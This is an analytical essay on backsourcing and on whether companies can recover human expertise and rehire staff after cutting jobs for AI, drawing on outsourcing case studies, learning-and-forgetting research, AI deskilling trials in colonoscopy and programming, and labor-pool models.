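*Backsourcing of Software Development* (Seide Molléri, Lassenius and Jørgensen, 2021) reviewed 17 papers that described 26 cases, six of them about software development. The companies brought work back in-house in different ways, but most faced the same five tasks, often several at once.

Leaving an outsourcing contract quickly can make the handover less orderly. One firm with 150,000 employees, whose relationship with its supplier had broken down, set an exit date and refused to extend it. The contract had no exit conditions, so they spent two months negotiating the handover. The firm then had to postpone new software development while it rebuilt its skills. A service company instead extended its contract by twelve months to get organized. NAV let its contracts run to their end dates and persuaded its suppliers to train its staff as they would have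 trained a new supplier. It also waived penalties for critical faults so that its employees could work on the code before the contracts ended.

**Finding people.** NAV grew from 90 developers in 2017 to 309 by 2021. It recruited on the open market and avoided poaching from its suppliers, although some of their staff applied anyway. NAV found that advertising for a developer on a particular benefit system worked better than advertising for a "senior developer." The service company had so much trouble finding network engineers that it paid an intermediary to hire and train them, then took them on itself after six months. Suppliers sometimes resisted losing staff. At the firm with the fixed exit date, the supplier took people with key skills off the project.

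**Transferring documents and systems.** NAV and its suppliers reviewed each system's documentation, remaining faults and any shortcuts in the code that would make later changes harder. A maker of CDs and DVDs bought the same hardware as its supplier to build and test its own version of the system.

Documents leave out tacit knowledge, so NAV put its own employees into the suppliers' teams, where some wrote code in pairs with the consultants. One team leader described the method as "You and you sit together and work." The transfer took two to six months, but some employees thought a newcomer needed up to two years to become fully productive. The suppliers charged for the hours they spent on the transfer, which gave them a reason to cooperate.

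Finally, the company has to rebuild its routines so that it can do the work without help and alongside everything else it does. NAV took over one system or a few at a time, formed teams that combined developers with benefits experts, and switched from quarterly to continuous software releases. In 2016, suppliers developed 91% of the systems the agency analyzed, but by the end of 2021, NAV itself developed 91% of those still in use.

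But NAV still depended on its suppliers. Many consultants stayed on as individual members of its teams, and outsiders did 28% of the work in 2021. NAV also lost some of its own knowledge during the change, because many of its functional advisors, who understood both the benefits and the systems, left as their roles disappeared. The study draws on interviews with 61 people, including nine from the suppliers. One of its three authors worked at NAV, which gave the researchers unusually good access but may also have made them more sympathetic to the agency.

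### Seven reversals at five companies

Ejodame and Oshri studied how the best way to recover knowledge depends on the work. In 2013 and 2014, they conducted 14 interviews about seven backsourcing events at five large, unnamed companies. They sorted the events by how much the task depended on other tasks in the company, and by whether it needed generic expertise, which people can pick up from instructions, or specific expertise, which takes experience in a specialist field.

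| Expertise | Dependence on other tasks | Example | How the company recovered the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Low | Freight tracking at a chemical distributor | Manuals, scripts and schedules |
| Generic | High | Dead customers' accounts at a bank | Finding out who in the bank knew what |
| Specific | Low | Detecting forged checks at the same bank | Learning by doing, within a group of specialists |
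| Specific | High | Running an insurer's data center | Specialists and other departments solving problems together |

The chemical distributor had paid a supplier for five years to plan and track trucks travelling to more than 100 places in Britain. A transport team of five took over the job, and employees needed only a day's training on the new software. One interviewee compared the change to getting a new phone when you already know how to make a call. The bank had a similar experience with an application that processed savings accounts, even though a supplier had run it for 11 years.

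Dealing with a dead customer's accounts was simple enough for the bank to recruit non-graduates. The hard part was knowing whom to ask, because a clerk might have to contact the mortgage, credit card and insurance departments in an order that depended on what the customer had owned. The bank used contact databases, and it brought over the supplier's team to cross-train its own staff.

Check fraud required a different kind of knowledge. Guidelines cover the routine comparisons with databases, but fraudsters keep inventing new methods, which staff learned to catch through experience. A fraudster can, for example, write a check for £1,200 with the first digit in disappearing ink. The receiving bank pays out £1,200, but the check reads £200 by the time it gets to the bank it was drawn on. The bank ran this service for two years before outsourcing it again, to a clearing house that it owned jointly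 with other major banks.

At the insurer's data center, specialists had to work closely with the rest of the company. One business unit needed at least 50% more storage and processing speed within four weeks, but the center could use only 5% more energy and had 8% of its space free. Engineers, technicians and the business unit had to work out a solution together, because they could not have found one in a manual. Years after taking the work back, the insurer was still simplifying its processes.

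The evidence for the scheme is thin. Nine of the 14 interviews took place at the chemical distributor, and three of the seven events come from only two interviewees at the bank. Everyone interviewed worked for a client, so the suppliers' side is missing. The study illustrates its four methods of recovery but doesn't test whether another method would have worked as well. The main distinction is still plausible, and it shows why a single claim about "outsourced knowledge" is too broad.

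### Did the knowledge come from the supplier's staff?

A pharmaceutical company in the same study does not fit Brown's argument well. It brought back the management of its servers, which needed specialists and close cooperation between departments. A supplier's knowledge should matter most for this kind of work, but the company recruited experienced people and ran a pilot, partly to see what it could do without the supplier. The recruits already had the skill, so it had survived in the labor pool, though not necessarily at that supplier.

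Other companies used a mixture of sources. One comparison in a review by Seide Molléri and colleagues lists four cases in which companies hired from the job market, four in which they transferred existing personnel and four in which they took on the supplier's employees. Some companies appear in more than one group, and no source is listed for many cases. Seven of the review's 26 events come from Ejodame and Oshri's study, so the review is not fully independent confirmation of that study.

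Companies in the software cases relied even less on buying back a team. In four of the six, Scandinavian companies moved the work to their own offices abroad. In one of these, four people spent three months learning from the company's existing employees, then returned to Ukraine and formed the core of new teams there.

Brown's account fits better where the client had moved a whole team to the supplier. *Adding experts' perceptions to complement existing research on information systems backsourcing* (von Bary, Westner and Strahringer, 2018) reports that the German industrial company thyssenkrupp had transferred staff to the IT supplier T-Systems, and that about 100 of them came back when thyssenkrupp ended the contract. According to InternetNews' *IBM Loses JPMorgan Outsourcing Deal*, the JPMorgan Chase staff who had moved to IBM were due to return in January 2005, along with the data centers,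 help desks and networks they ran. In such cases, the supplier had kept the client's former team employed and mostly together. An employer that lays people off because of AI scatters them, so this part of Brown's contrast is sound.

But getting the same people back did not guarantee that they would work as well as before. Current and former JPMorgan employees described low morale and reduced productivity "over the past several years" in interviews for CIO's *Backsourcing Pain*. Some IT projects slowed, and some daily tasks went undone. The bank denied that it had struggled. Its spokesperson said the transition was smooth because the returning staff "simply changed employers, not jobs."

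One of them, the network engineer David Rosario, had to interview for his own job when it moved to IBM. When he returned to the bank, he found staff from Bank One, with which it had merged, doing the same work. His department soon planned to eliminate 12 jobs, including his, although he had already found another position at the bank. He told CIO that he had lost his trust in management long before.

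Both accounts could be true. The returning staff may have remembered how to run the networks but been unwilling to start a long project while they expected to lose their jobs. The employees were describing a period that also included the outsourcing and the merger, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the return. Still, the case suggests that employers who rehire people after AI job cuts can recover their knowledge but get less work from them if the first layoff destroyed their trust.

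### When clients could not buy the knowledge back

A government agency in the review tried to bring its software back in-house and failed. It had prepared carefully, with a planning team, a pilot, a transition plan and a list of risks. But the parts of the software depended heavily on one another, and the agency could not absorb the knowledge in time, even though the supplier's staff still had it. The agency returned to its original outsourcing arrangement.

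This was the only failed attempt among the 26 cases, but failures are probably more common. Lassenius and colleagues suggest that unsuccessful attempts may go unpublished, and they note that earlier studies judged success only by the opinions of managers and other participants. Some companies also consider taking work back but never try, such as a food manufacturer and a bank in the review that chose to switch suppliers instead.

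One telecommunications company had taught its supplier how to make its products, and the supplier then began to compete with it. Someone involved said that the company now had to pay "a huge amount" to take back that part of the work. The company thus faced the kind of surprise cost that Brown expects from AI, even though the people with the skill were still working.

### When a whole region loses a skill

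Gary Pisano and Willy Shih of Harvard Business School describe a larger loss in *Restoring American Competitiveness* (2009). Manufacturers in a region share toolmakers, parts suppliers, trained engineers and research links, which Pisano and Shih call an "industrial commons." Each company may have good reasons to move production abroad, but when many do, the local toolmakers lose their customers and engineers train for other work. Even a manufacturer that outsourced nothing then has trouble finding suppliers and staff.

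Their best-known example is Amazon's Kindle. E Ink, an American company, had developed the Kindle's electronic ink, but the display came from Taiwan. The skills needed to produce it had moved to Asia along with the manufacture of flat-panel screens. An American firm that wanted to make such displays at home could not simply have hired back a team from a local supplier.

This is probably a closer precedent for Brown's worry about AI than a single company's IT contract, because the damage comes from many employers making the same choice. It also weakens Brown's contrast, since it suggests that outsourcing could also leave a region without the people it needed. The important difference is that Taiwan still had those people, so a company could move production there or pay for training. Neither would be possible if nobody anywhere practiced the skill.

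Critics doubt that losing manufacturing does this much harm. The economist Jagdish Bhagwati has disputed the broader idea that manufacturing deserves special treatment, arguing that services can be just as innovative. Apple is a counterexample to the strongest version of the argument, because it has kept designing successful products in California while contractors in Asia assemble most of them. Pisano and Shih later accepted that companies can safely separate design from production when the process is mature and the designers don't need to know much about it. But these objections are about whether the loss matters, and they don't show that a region can easily get the skill back.

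### What could replace the supplier after AI job cuts?

Ejodame and Oshri studied only outsourcing, so the following application of their scheme to AI is inference, not a research finding. A company that wants people to do automated work again could learn how from its former staff, rivals' staff, its old records, or the AI system's logs and instructions. The ratings below are judgments about how well each source could replace a cooperative supplier.

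| Work | Former staff | Rivals' staff | Old records | AI logs and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freight tracking | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Dead customers' accounts | Good | Poor | Fair | Fair |
| Detecting forged checks | Good | Good | Poor | Fair |
| Running a data center | Good at first | Fair | Poor | Fair |

The last column is the most uncertain. To automate a task, a company usually has to write down what it wants the system to do, and it can keep a log of every case. That may leave it with better records than many outsourcing clients had. A capable AI system can also answer a trainee's questions, and there are no key employees to withhold. Brown is right that a machine leaves no team to hire, but the company may still be able to learn from the system and its records.

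An AI system's logs show what it did but may not show why, and they can't include what the old staff never told anyone. Their value for training also depends on why the company wants people back. The logs may be full of good examples if customers just prefer to deal with a person, but if the AI did the work badly, trainees could learn its mistakes. Companies that had outsourced to incompetent suppliers faced much the same difficulty.

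Losing the supplier would hardly matter for freight tracking, because new employees could learn the job from the instructions without having done it before. Ejodame and Oshri put call centers in the same category, which suggests that some of the customer service jobs cut for AI should be among the easiest to restore. But sorting out complaints that involve several departments is more like handling a dead customer's accounts, so those jobs would probably be harder to restore.

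For those accounts, a clerk from a rival bank would be a poor substitute for former staff, who would know how this particular bank works. Colleagues in the mortgage and insurance departments could also explain their part of the process, if the bank had not automated their jobs too. The logs would help by showing the order in which the system had handled thousands of different cases, although contacts and procedures change.

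Knowledge of check fraud, by contrast, transfers between banks because forgers use similar tricks on all of them. A specialist hired from a rival would know most of what a former employee knew. Trainees could also practice on logged cases later confirmed as fraud, though the logs might omit forgeries that the system missed. If every bank sent its checks to one automated clearing house, no rival would have specialists to hire.

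The data center would be the hardest to recover. Outside specialists wouldn't know the company's systems, and former employees' knowledge might soon be out of date. Some people at NAV thought new developers took two years to become fully productive, even though they could sit beside the supplier's consultants. After automation, newcomers would have to rely on records and the AI system. The AI could explain the current code and settings, but not why an engineer had rejected a different design years earlier, unless somebody had written that down. For this kind of work, a company would be wise to keep a few specialists working alongside the AI and have them occasionally run part of the system without it.

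## What does a company lose when AI takes over its routine work?

Companies that keep a few specialists alongside their AI usually plan to give the AI the routine 90% of the work and the specialists the hard 10%. Brown thinks this plan fails because the two parts of the job depend on each other. Klarna has divided its customer service this way for about a year, and Brown admits that nobody knows yet whether it works.

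Brown's objection combines two claims. The first is that people notice unusual cases while working through ordinary ones, so a company that stops doing the ordinary work stops noticing the unusual cases. The second is that people get good at rare problems "by grinding through a thousand ordinary ones." Either claim could be true without the other. Even if an AI system flagged every unusual case, trainees would still have little to practice on.

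The evidence for the training claim is stronger. In most experiments, beginners who take answers from AI learn less than those who work without it, though a large study of customer service found the opposite. It is much less certain that AI erodes the skills of experienced people.

### Hard cases that look ordinary

Suppose a claims office handles 1,000 claims a year, 900 of them routine and 100 hard. Of the hard ones, 60 look hard on arrival, perhaps because the claimant has hired a lawyer. The other 40 look ordinary, such as one for a kitchen leak that turns out to be the third at the same address. Adjusters who work through every file notice 36 of these 40.

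The office then gives the 940 claims that look routine to an AI system. If the system flags only 20 of the 40 disguised claims for a person, the office mishandles 20 hard claims a year instead of four. If it flags 38, the office mishandles only two, and if it flags 36, the office does as well as before. Whether Brown's point about detection holds therefore depends on how good the system is, and that could change with the next model.

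Brown doubts that a machine will ever stop to ask whether it is answering the right question. That may be true of a system instructed only to settle claims, but a company can also instruct it to look for anything odd. Some AI is designed only to detect what people overlook, such as software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials in which such software raised the share of patients with a detected precancerous growth by 8.1 percentage points. Later studies of everyday practice have found smaller benefits or none.

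The office also needs to find out how many claims its system gets wrong. Suppose the system passes on the 20 disguised claims it detects and 40 routine ones it flags by mistake. It settles the remaining 880, including 20 hard claims that it should have passed on. If adjusters recheck a random tenth of these, they will review 88 files and find, on average, two of the 20 mistakes. Rechecking corrects few mistakes, but it lets the office estimate that roughly 2% of its automated settlements are wrong. The estimate for any one year would be rough, because the sample could easily contain none of the mistakes or five of them.

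Having an adjuster watch the system work would be a poor substitute. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a classic paper on industrial control rooms, Bainbridge notes that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a screen on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. Bainbridge recommended alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails.

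### What ordinary cases teach

The argument about training draws on the idea of tacit knowledge. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." His example was a familiar face, which most people can pick out of a crowd without being able to explain how. An experienced adjuster may likewise sense that an insurance claim is wrong before finding the reason, and a trainee can't learn this from a manual.

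The economist Kenneth Arrow (1962) argued in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* that people learn by trying to solve problems, and therefore only while they are working. One of his examples was aircraft production, where the labor needed for the nth airframe of a given type had fallen roughly in proportion to n^(−1/3). Each doubling of the total number built therefore cut the labor per airframe by about a fifth:

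1 − 2^(−1/3) ≈ 21%

A factory that has built one airframe needs to build only one more to get the 21% saving, but a factory that has built 500 needs to build another 500. Arrow also held that workers learn less and less from repeating essentially the same problem, so they need new problems to keep improving. His theory supports Brown's view that practice is necessary, but it also suggests that an adjuster learns very little from the thousandth ordinary claim.

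This makes a large difference in the claims office. Before automation, five adjusters each handled 200 claims a year, 20 of them hard. Over five years, each would see 1,000 claims, including 100 hard ones. After automation, 120 claims a year still reach a person: 60 that look hard, 20 other hard ones that the system rightly passes on, and 40 routine ones that it passes on by mistake. Hard claims take longer, so suppose the office keeps two adjusters, who each handle 60 claims a year, 40 of them hard.

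| Experience of one adjuster | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to handle 1,000 claims of any kind | 5 years | Nearly 17 years |
| Time to handle 100 hard claims | 5 years | 2.5 years |

Training now takes more than three times as long if judgment comes from the number of claims handled, but half as long if it comes from the hard ones. Brown assumes that the number matters and offers no evidence for it. A vendor who promises that automation will free people for more interesting work is in effect assuming that the hard claims matter.

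People probably need enough ordinary cases to learn what normal looks like, after which further ones add little. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which trainees' detection rates stopped changing after an initial 300 colonoscopies. In another, adequate detection took 325 procedures on men and 539 on women. These figures are not far from Brown's thousand, but they also mean that the benefit of routine practice runs out.

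A company could supply that practice in other ways. A trainee who worked through ten closed claims a day would finish 1,000 in 100 working days and could check each decision against what happened later. Bainbridge thought that even a primitive simulator could teach the basic behavior of an industrial process, and suggested letting operators take manual control for a short period in each shift. But nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and old claims would contain no examples of a fraud invented last month.

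The office used to train five adjusters and now trains two, so fewer people in the labor pool will know the work, however quickly or well those two learn.

### How quickly organizations forget

Economists and management researchers have measured what happens to know-how when production slows. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Lanier Benkard (2000) found that the labor Lockheed needed to build each L-1011 TriStar airliner rose again after the company cut production in the mid-1970s. An ordinary learning curve doesn't predict such a rise, because it assumes that labor per plane falls as the total number built grows, and that total can't go down.

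Benkard explained this with a stock of experience that shrinks unless new work replenishes it. The estimated loss was about 4% a month, so experience changed roughly as follows:

Experience this month = 0.96 × experience last month + planes built last month

If production stops, about 78% of the experience is left after six months, 61% after a year and 23% after three years. If production continues at a steady rate, experience levels off at 25 months' worth of output, because the 4% lost each month then equals one month's production. A company that had made the same product steadily for 20 years would have little more usable experience than one that had made it for six.

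Other estimates of how quickly organizations lose knowledge differ greatly. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple, 1990) studied American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. Its figures implied that a yard kept only 75% of its knowledge from one month to the next, which would leave about 3% after a year without production. Peter Thompson later reanalyzed the shipyard records and found much slower forgetting. Applying any of these rates to a claims office would be unwise because its work and records are very different.

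The studies still help show how long a company can wait before reversing an AI job cut. At Benkard's rate, a company that reversed a cut within six months, as many in the Careerminds survey did, would have lost about a fifth of its experience, and one that waited three years would have lost more than three-quarters, assuming nobody practiced the work in the meantime. Former employees who found similar jobs elsewhere would have kept their general skill, though not their knowledge of the company's own customers and systems.

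A factory that cuts production usually loses people and practice at the same time, and Benkard considered layoffs and turnover a plausible cause of the forgetting at Lockheed. A company that has lost people can try to rehire them or hire similar workers, but if its people have stayed and fallen out of practice, it has to retrain them and may not realize that it needs to.

### Skill that fades in people who stay

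A Finnish IT services company with nearly 1,000 employees found that its accountants had forgotten how to do a task they were still responsible for. For over a decade, software had done the accounting for fixed assets, such as equipment that loses value each year. In 2015, the company replaced this software with a general system that left most of those calculations to staff with spreadsheets. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues interviewed employees and the software's supplier for *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018). The accountants had to relearn complex procedures, and those involved thought mistakes were likely.

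These accountants still knew what it meant to write off an asset, but they had lost some of their practical ability to do it, and nobody had noticed while the software worked. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a longer study of accountants who lost such software, warns that neither workers nor managers may recognize the decline. One accountant said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things."

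The Finnish case fits Brown's explanation that outsourced knowledge survived because the supplier's staff were still doing the work every day. The Finnish accountants kept their jobs but stopped practicing, and their skill faded. A company that automates work can therefore lose know-how even if it lays nobody off. Still, the Finnish company had people who understood accounting and could relearn the task, so the loss was disruptive but not permanent.

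The most widely discussed evidence on AI itself comes from four endoscopy centers in Poland. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before the centers introduced polyp-detection software and in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Once the centers had the software, the examination date determined whether it was on, so doctors couldn't reserve it for particular patients.

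The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra workload could explain the result.

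*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes other published objections. The study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the colon, and it found no significant fall in adenomas per patient or in the detection of advanced adenomas, which matter most. Those averaged 0.062 per colonoscopy before the software was introduced and 0.063 after. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower share than before they first used it. If dependence on the software were the whole explanation, their performance should have recovered whenever they had it. The patients or the working conditions had probably also changed, although after adjustment the shortfall with the software on was small enough to be due to chance.

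A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after they lost it. They counted polyps of at least five millimeters instead of adenomas. The six experienced doctors found at least one such polyp in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% afterward, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

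Both results could be correct. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so they may have paid less attention when it was off, whereas the Norwegians had given it up entirely. If so, the loss is a habit of relying on AI, which may fade once the AI is gone. That would help a company that wants its staff to take over from AI again. However, the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period, so they never stopped practicing. Neither study can show what happens to people who hand over the whole task for years, as the Finnish accountants had.

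Evidence from other fields is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), some junior recruiters feared that they couldn't do parts of their job without AI, and one was practicing in case she lost access to ChatGPT. Such fears show dependence but not necessarily lost skill, because beginners may never have had the skills in the first place.

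*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) surveyed software developers, who described a change much like the one Brown worries about. They said that when they used AI, they spent less time searching documentation, stepping through code to find faults and talking problems over with colleagues. They also said they lost track more often of what their code was supposed to do, but solved hard problems on their own about as often as before. AI had apparently taken over much of the ordinary work around the hard problems, but not the problems themselves. The survey recorded developers' impressions and did not test whether they had become worse at solving hard problems.

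### Do beginners keep what they gain?

AI often helps beginners more than experts, which is the best reason to hope it could replace the training that routine work used to provide. To find out whether the beginners have learned anything, researchers have to test them without AI.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The assistant did not make people reliably faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. On the quiz, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper's figure of 4.15 points out of 27 implies a slightly smaller gap, about 15 percentage points. Anthropic sells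 AI coding tools, so this finding runs against its commercial interest.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them how. This fairly directly supports Brown's training claim, because debugging is the skill a person needs when the AI gets something wrong.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and identified six patterns of use.

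| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
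| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The programmers who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI, and took only two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything. An employer might therefore preserve much of the learning without losing much time, if it could get trainees to work that way. But the groups were tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions.

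Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar pattern with far more people. In one experiment, participants solved fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, and the researchers then removed the assistant without warning. Those who had used it solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% in the control group. The comparison was somewhat unfair because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. A second experiment instead screened participants with a test before the AI was available, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

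In that second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. Those who did solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%, whereas those who had asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and some participants may simply have resented losing the help. Participants also earned the same whether or not they answered correctly, so an employee who has to settle a claim correctly would have more reason to persist.

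Students who used AI also remembered less of their own work. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes an experiment with 55 people. The AI group finished one task in about half the time but scored 41% on a quiz about the work immediately afterward, compared with 53% for the others. Two days later, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of those who had written theirs alone.

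Sometimes beginners are no better or worse at a task after using AI than they were before. In a trial with almost 1,000 management consultants, which *Brainrot* (2026) describes, those with AI did better at data science tasks, but Shen and Tamkin report that the improvement disappeared when they lost access. The seven inexperienced endoscopists in the Norwegian trial found polyps in 31.9% of patients before they had the software, 39.5% while they used it, and 36.3% afterward. But the patients were also older by the last phase, and after adjustment there was no reliable gain over the starting point. Some of the seven did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in that phase, so the trial could have missed a modest lasting benefit.

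The main exception comes from customer service, where several well-known AI reversals took place. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied support agents whose software suggested replies during customer chats. Agents with the software resolved about 15% more issues per hour, and the least experienced improved most. When the software went down, agents who had used it for some time still worked faster than they had before they got it, so they had evidently learned something from its suggestions.

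Those suggestions came from a model trained on the company's chats, which had picked up habits of the best agents that nobody had written down. AI can therefore pass on some tacit knowledge, which Brown's argument doesn't allow for. But the agents still read each suggestion, decided whether to use it and saw how the customer responded. The study is good evidence about AI that helps people with routine work, but it doesn't show what beginners learn when AI does that work without them.

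The tool's design may also matter. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which high school students who practiced mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, while a version designed to guide them partly prevented the harm.

Two other studies found no loss, but neither is strong evidence that AI is harmless. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), programmers who read unfamiliar code scored 3.22 out of 4 on a quiz with AI and 3.23 without it. About half of all attempts earned full marks, so the quiz may have been too easy to reveal a difference. In *Patterns of Learner-AI Interaction and Academic Performance in an Object-Oriented Programming Course* (2026), students who used AI in different ways got similar results on assessments they took without it, but the study didn't compare them with students who never used AI.

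### Which work fits Brown's claim

Brown's claim fits work in which hard cases look like easy ones and people learn to tell them apart by handling both. Detecting check fraud is a good example, because a forged check is meant to look ordinary and specialists learn forgers' new tricks through experience. Reviewing car designs for likely failures is probably another. A company that automates most of this work should expect its supply of experts to shrink, even if the AI makes few mistakes.

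This argument applies poorly where a simple rule can identify the hard cases. If an insurer sends every claim above $50,000 or with an injured claimant to a person, and few of the other claims turn out to be complicated, it loses little by automating the rest. A company also loses little when employees don't learn much from the routine work. For example, tracking a thousand trucks on a screen doesn't teach someone to negotiate with the trucking company.

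An accountant can relearn fixed-asset accounting because the rules are written down, but a company that needs the work done next week may not have time to wait. In customer service, the loss depends on the task. An agent who answers password questions all day may learn little about billing disputes, while one who sees hundreds of ordinary bills may be quicker to notice an unusual charge.

Better AI will weaken one half of Brown's claim and strengthen the other. If the claims office's system recognized 39 of the 40 disguised claims, the detection problem would almost disappear. But if it also learned to settle most of the hard claims, the remaining adjusters would get hardly any practice, and the office would depend on them only when something went badly wrong. Bainbridge saw this problem in 1983 and concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training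 their operators, an expense that a manager whose system rarely fails will find hard to justify.

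## Is it getting harder to hire the people back?

Most employers that cut jobs for AI can probably still find experienced people to hire. But employers are hiring fewer beginners in the occupations most exposed to AI, and if that continues, experienced workers could become scarce in the 2030s. Brown's claim that employers are losing the option to rehire therefore seems premature in 2026, though it may prove right in occupations that still need people a decade from now.

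Rehiring could become harder for three reasons. Laid-off workers may take other jobs or refuse to return within weeks. Their skills may fade over months or years without practice. Employers may also train too few newcomers to replace people who retire or change occupation, and the effects take years to appear.

An employer can lose a worker without the labor pool shrinking. If an insurer lays off a claims adjuster who then joins a rival, the insurer has to outbid the rival to get that person back, but the industry has as many adjusters as before. If the adjuster retires or retrains as a nurse, the industry has one fewer. Few people in SHL's poll ruled out returning to their old employer, so refusals probably raise the cost of rehiring more than they prevent it.

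There is little sign yet of a general shortage of workers. Only 13% of the more than 2,000 UK employers surveyed in autumn 2025 by the CIPD, a British professional body for HR, expected significant problems filling vacancies in the next six months. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites figures from the job site Indeed for May 2026. Senior-level postings were 14.7% higher than a year earlier, so employers wanted experienced people. But workers with more than ten years' experience were the largest group applying for entry-level jobs, which suggests many of them could not find work at their own level.

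### How quickly would the labor pool shrink?

A simple model shows how slowly a fall in training takes effect. Suppose that 100,000 people are qualified for an occupation. Each year 5% of them retire or move to other work, and 5,000 newcomers qualify, which keeps the pool the same size. Its size changes as follows:

People next year = 0.95 × people this year + newcomers

| Newcomers per year | After six months | After 5 years | After 10 years |
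|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 4,000 | 99,500 | 95,500 | 92,000 |
| 2,500 | 98,700 | 88,700 | 79,900 |
| 0 | 97,500 | 77,400 | 59,900 |

Even if every employer stopped training at once, a company that reversed its cuts within six months would hardly notice, so quick rehiring today doesn't rule out a shortage later.

The model counts newcomers only once they have qualified, which adds a further delay. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) estimates that a software developer whose early training suffered in 2025 would not be expected to do senior work until 2030 to 2035. If training takes five years, a fall in junior hiring that began in 2023 would not reduce the number of newly qualified people until 2028. By 2029, when Gartner forecasts costly rehiring, the pool of qualified people would be only 1% smaller if junior hiring had fallen by a fifth, or 2.5%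 smaller if it had halved. Higher rehiring costs by then would have to come mostly from something else, such as growing demand.

Fading skills would speed up the decline. Suppose employers also lay off 20,000 of the 100,000, and each year a fifth of those still qualified forget too much to return or leave the occupation for good. After five years, about 6,600 of the 20,000 could still do the job. The pool would then have about 79,800 people if entry had halved and 68,500 if it had stopped, 8,900 fewer in each case than without the layoffs. Only about 1,600 of that loss would occur in the first six months. The rate of a fifth a year is a guess, and Benkard's estimate for Lockheed's aircraft production implies a loss about twice as fast.

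Demand matters at least as much as supply. If the occupation starts with 95,000 jobs and the number grows by 2% a year, employers will want about 104,900 people after five years. If entry were halved, they would be 16,200 people short. But if AI removes 30% of the jobs, employers will want only 66,500 people, and there would be 10,900 more workers than jobs even if nobody had entered the occupation for five years.

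### Are fewer beginners getting in?

The most detailed evidence on beginners comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to AI. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three:

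0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the same occupations grew by about 10%, so the supply of experienced people at these firms was still increasing.

Employers hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. The pool of workers can therefore shrink without any job cuts attributed to AI, and a company that never laid anyone off may contribute as much to a later shortage as one that did.

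One finding weakens Brown's argument. Employment of young workers fell in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, while employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. If the jobs losing beginners rely mostly on knowledge that is already written down, employers should be able to restore it more easily than Brown fears. But few occupations depend on only one kind of knowledge. A junior programmer can learn a language from a manual but learns from experience which shortcuts cause trouble.

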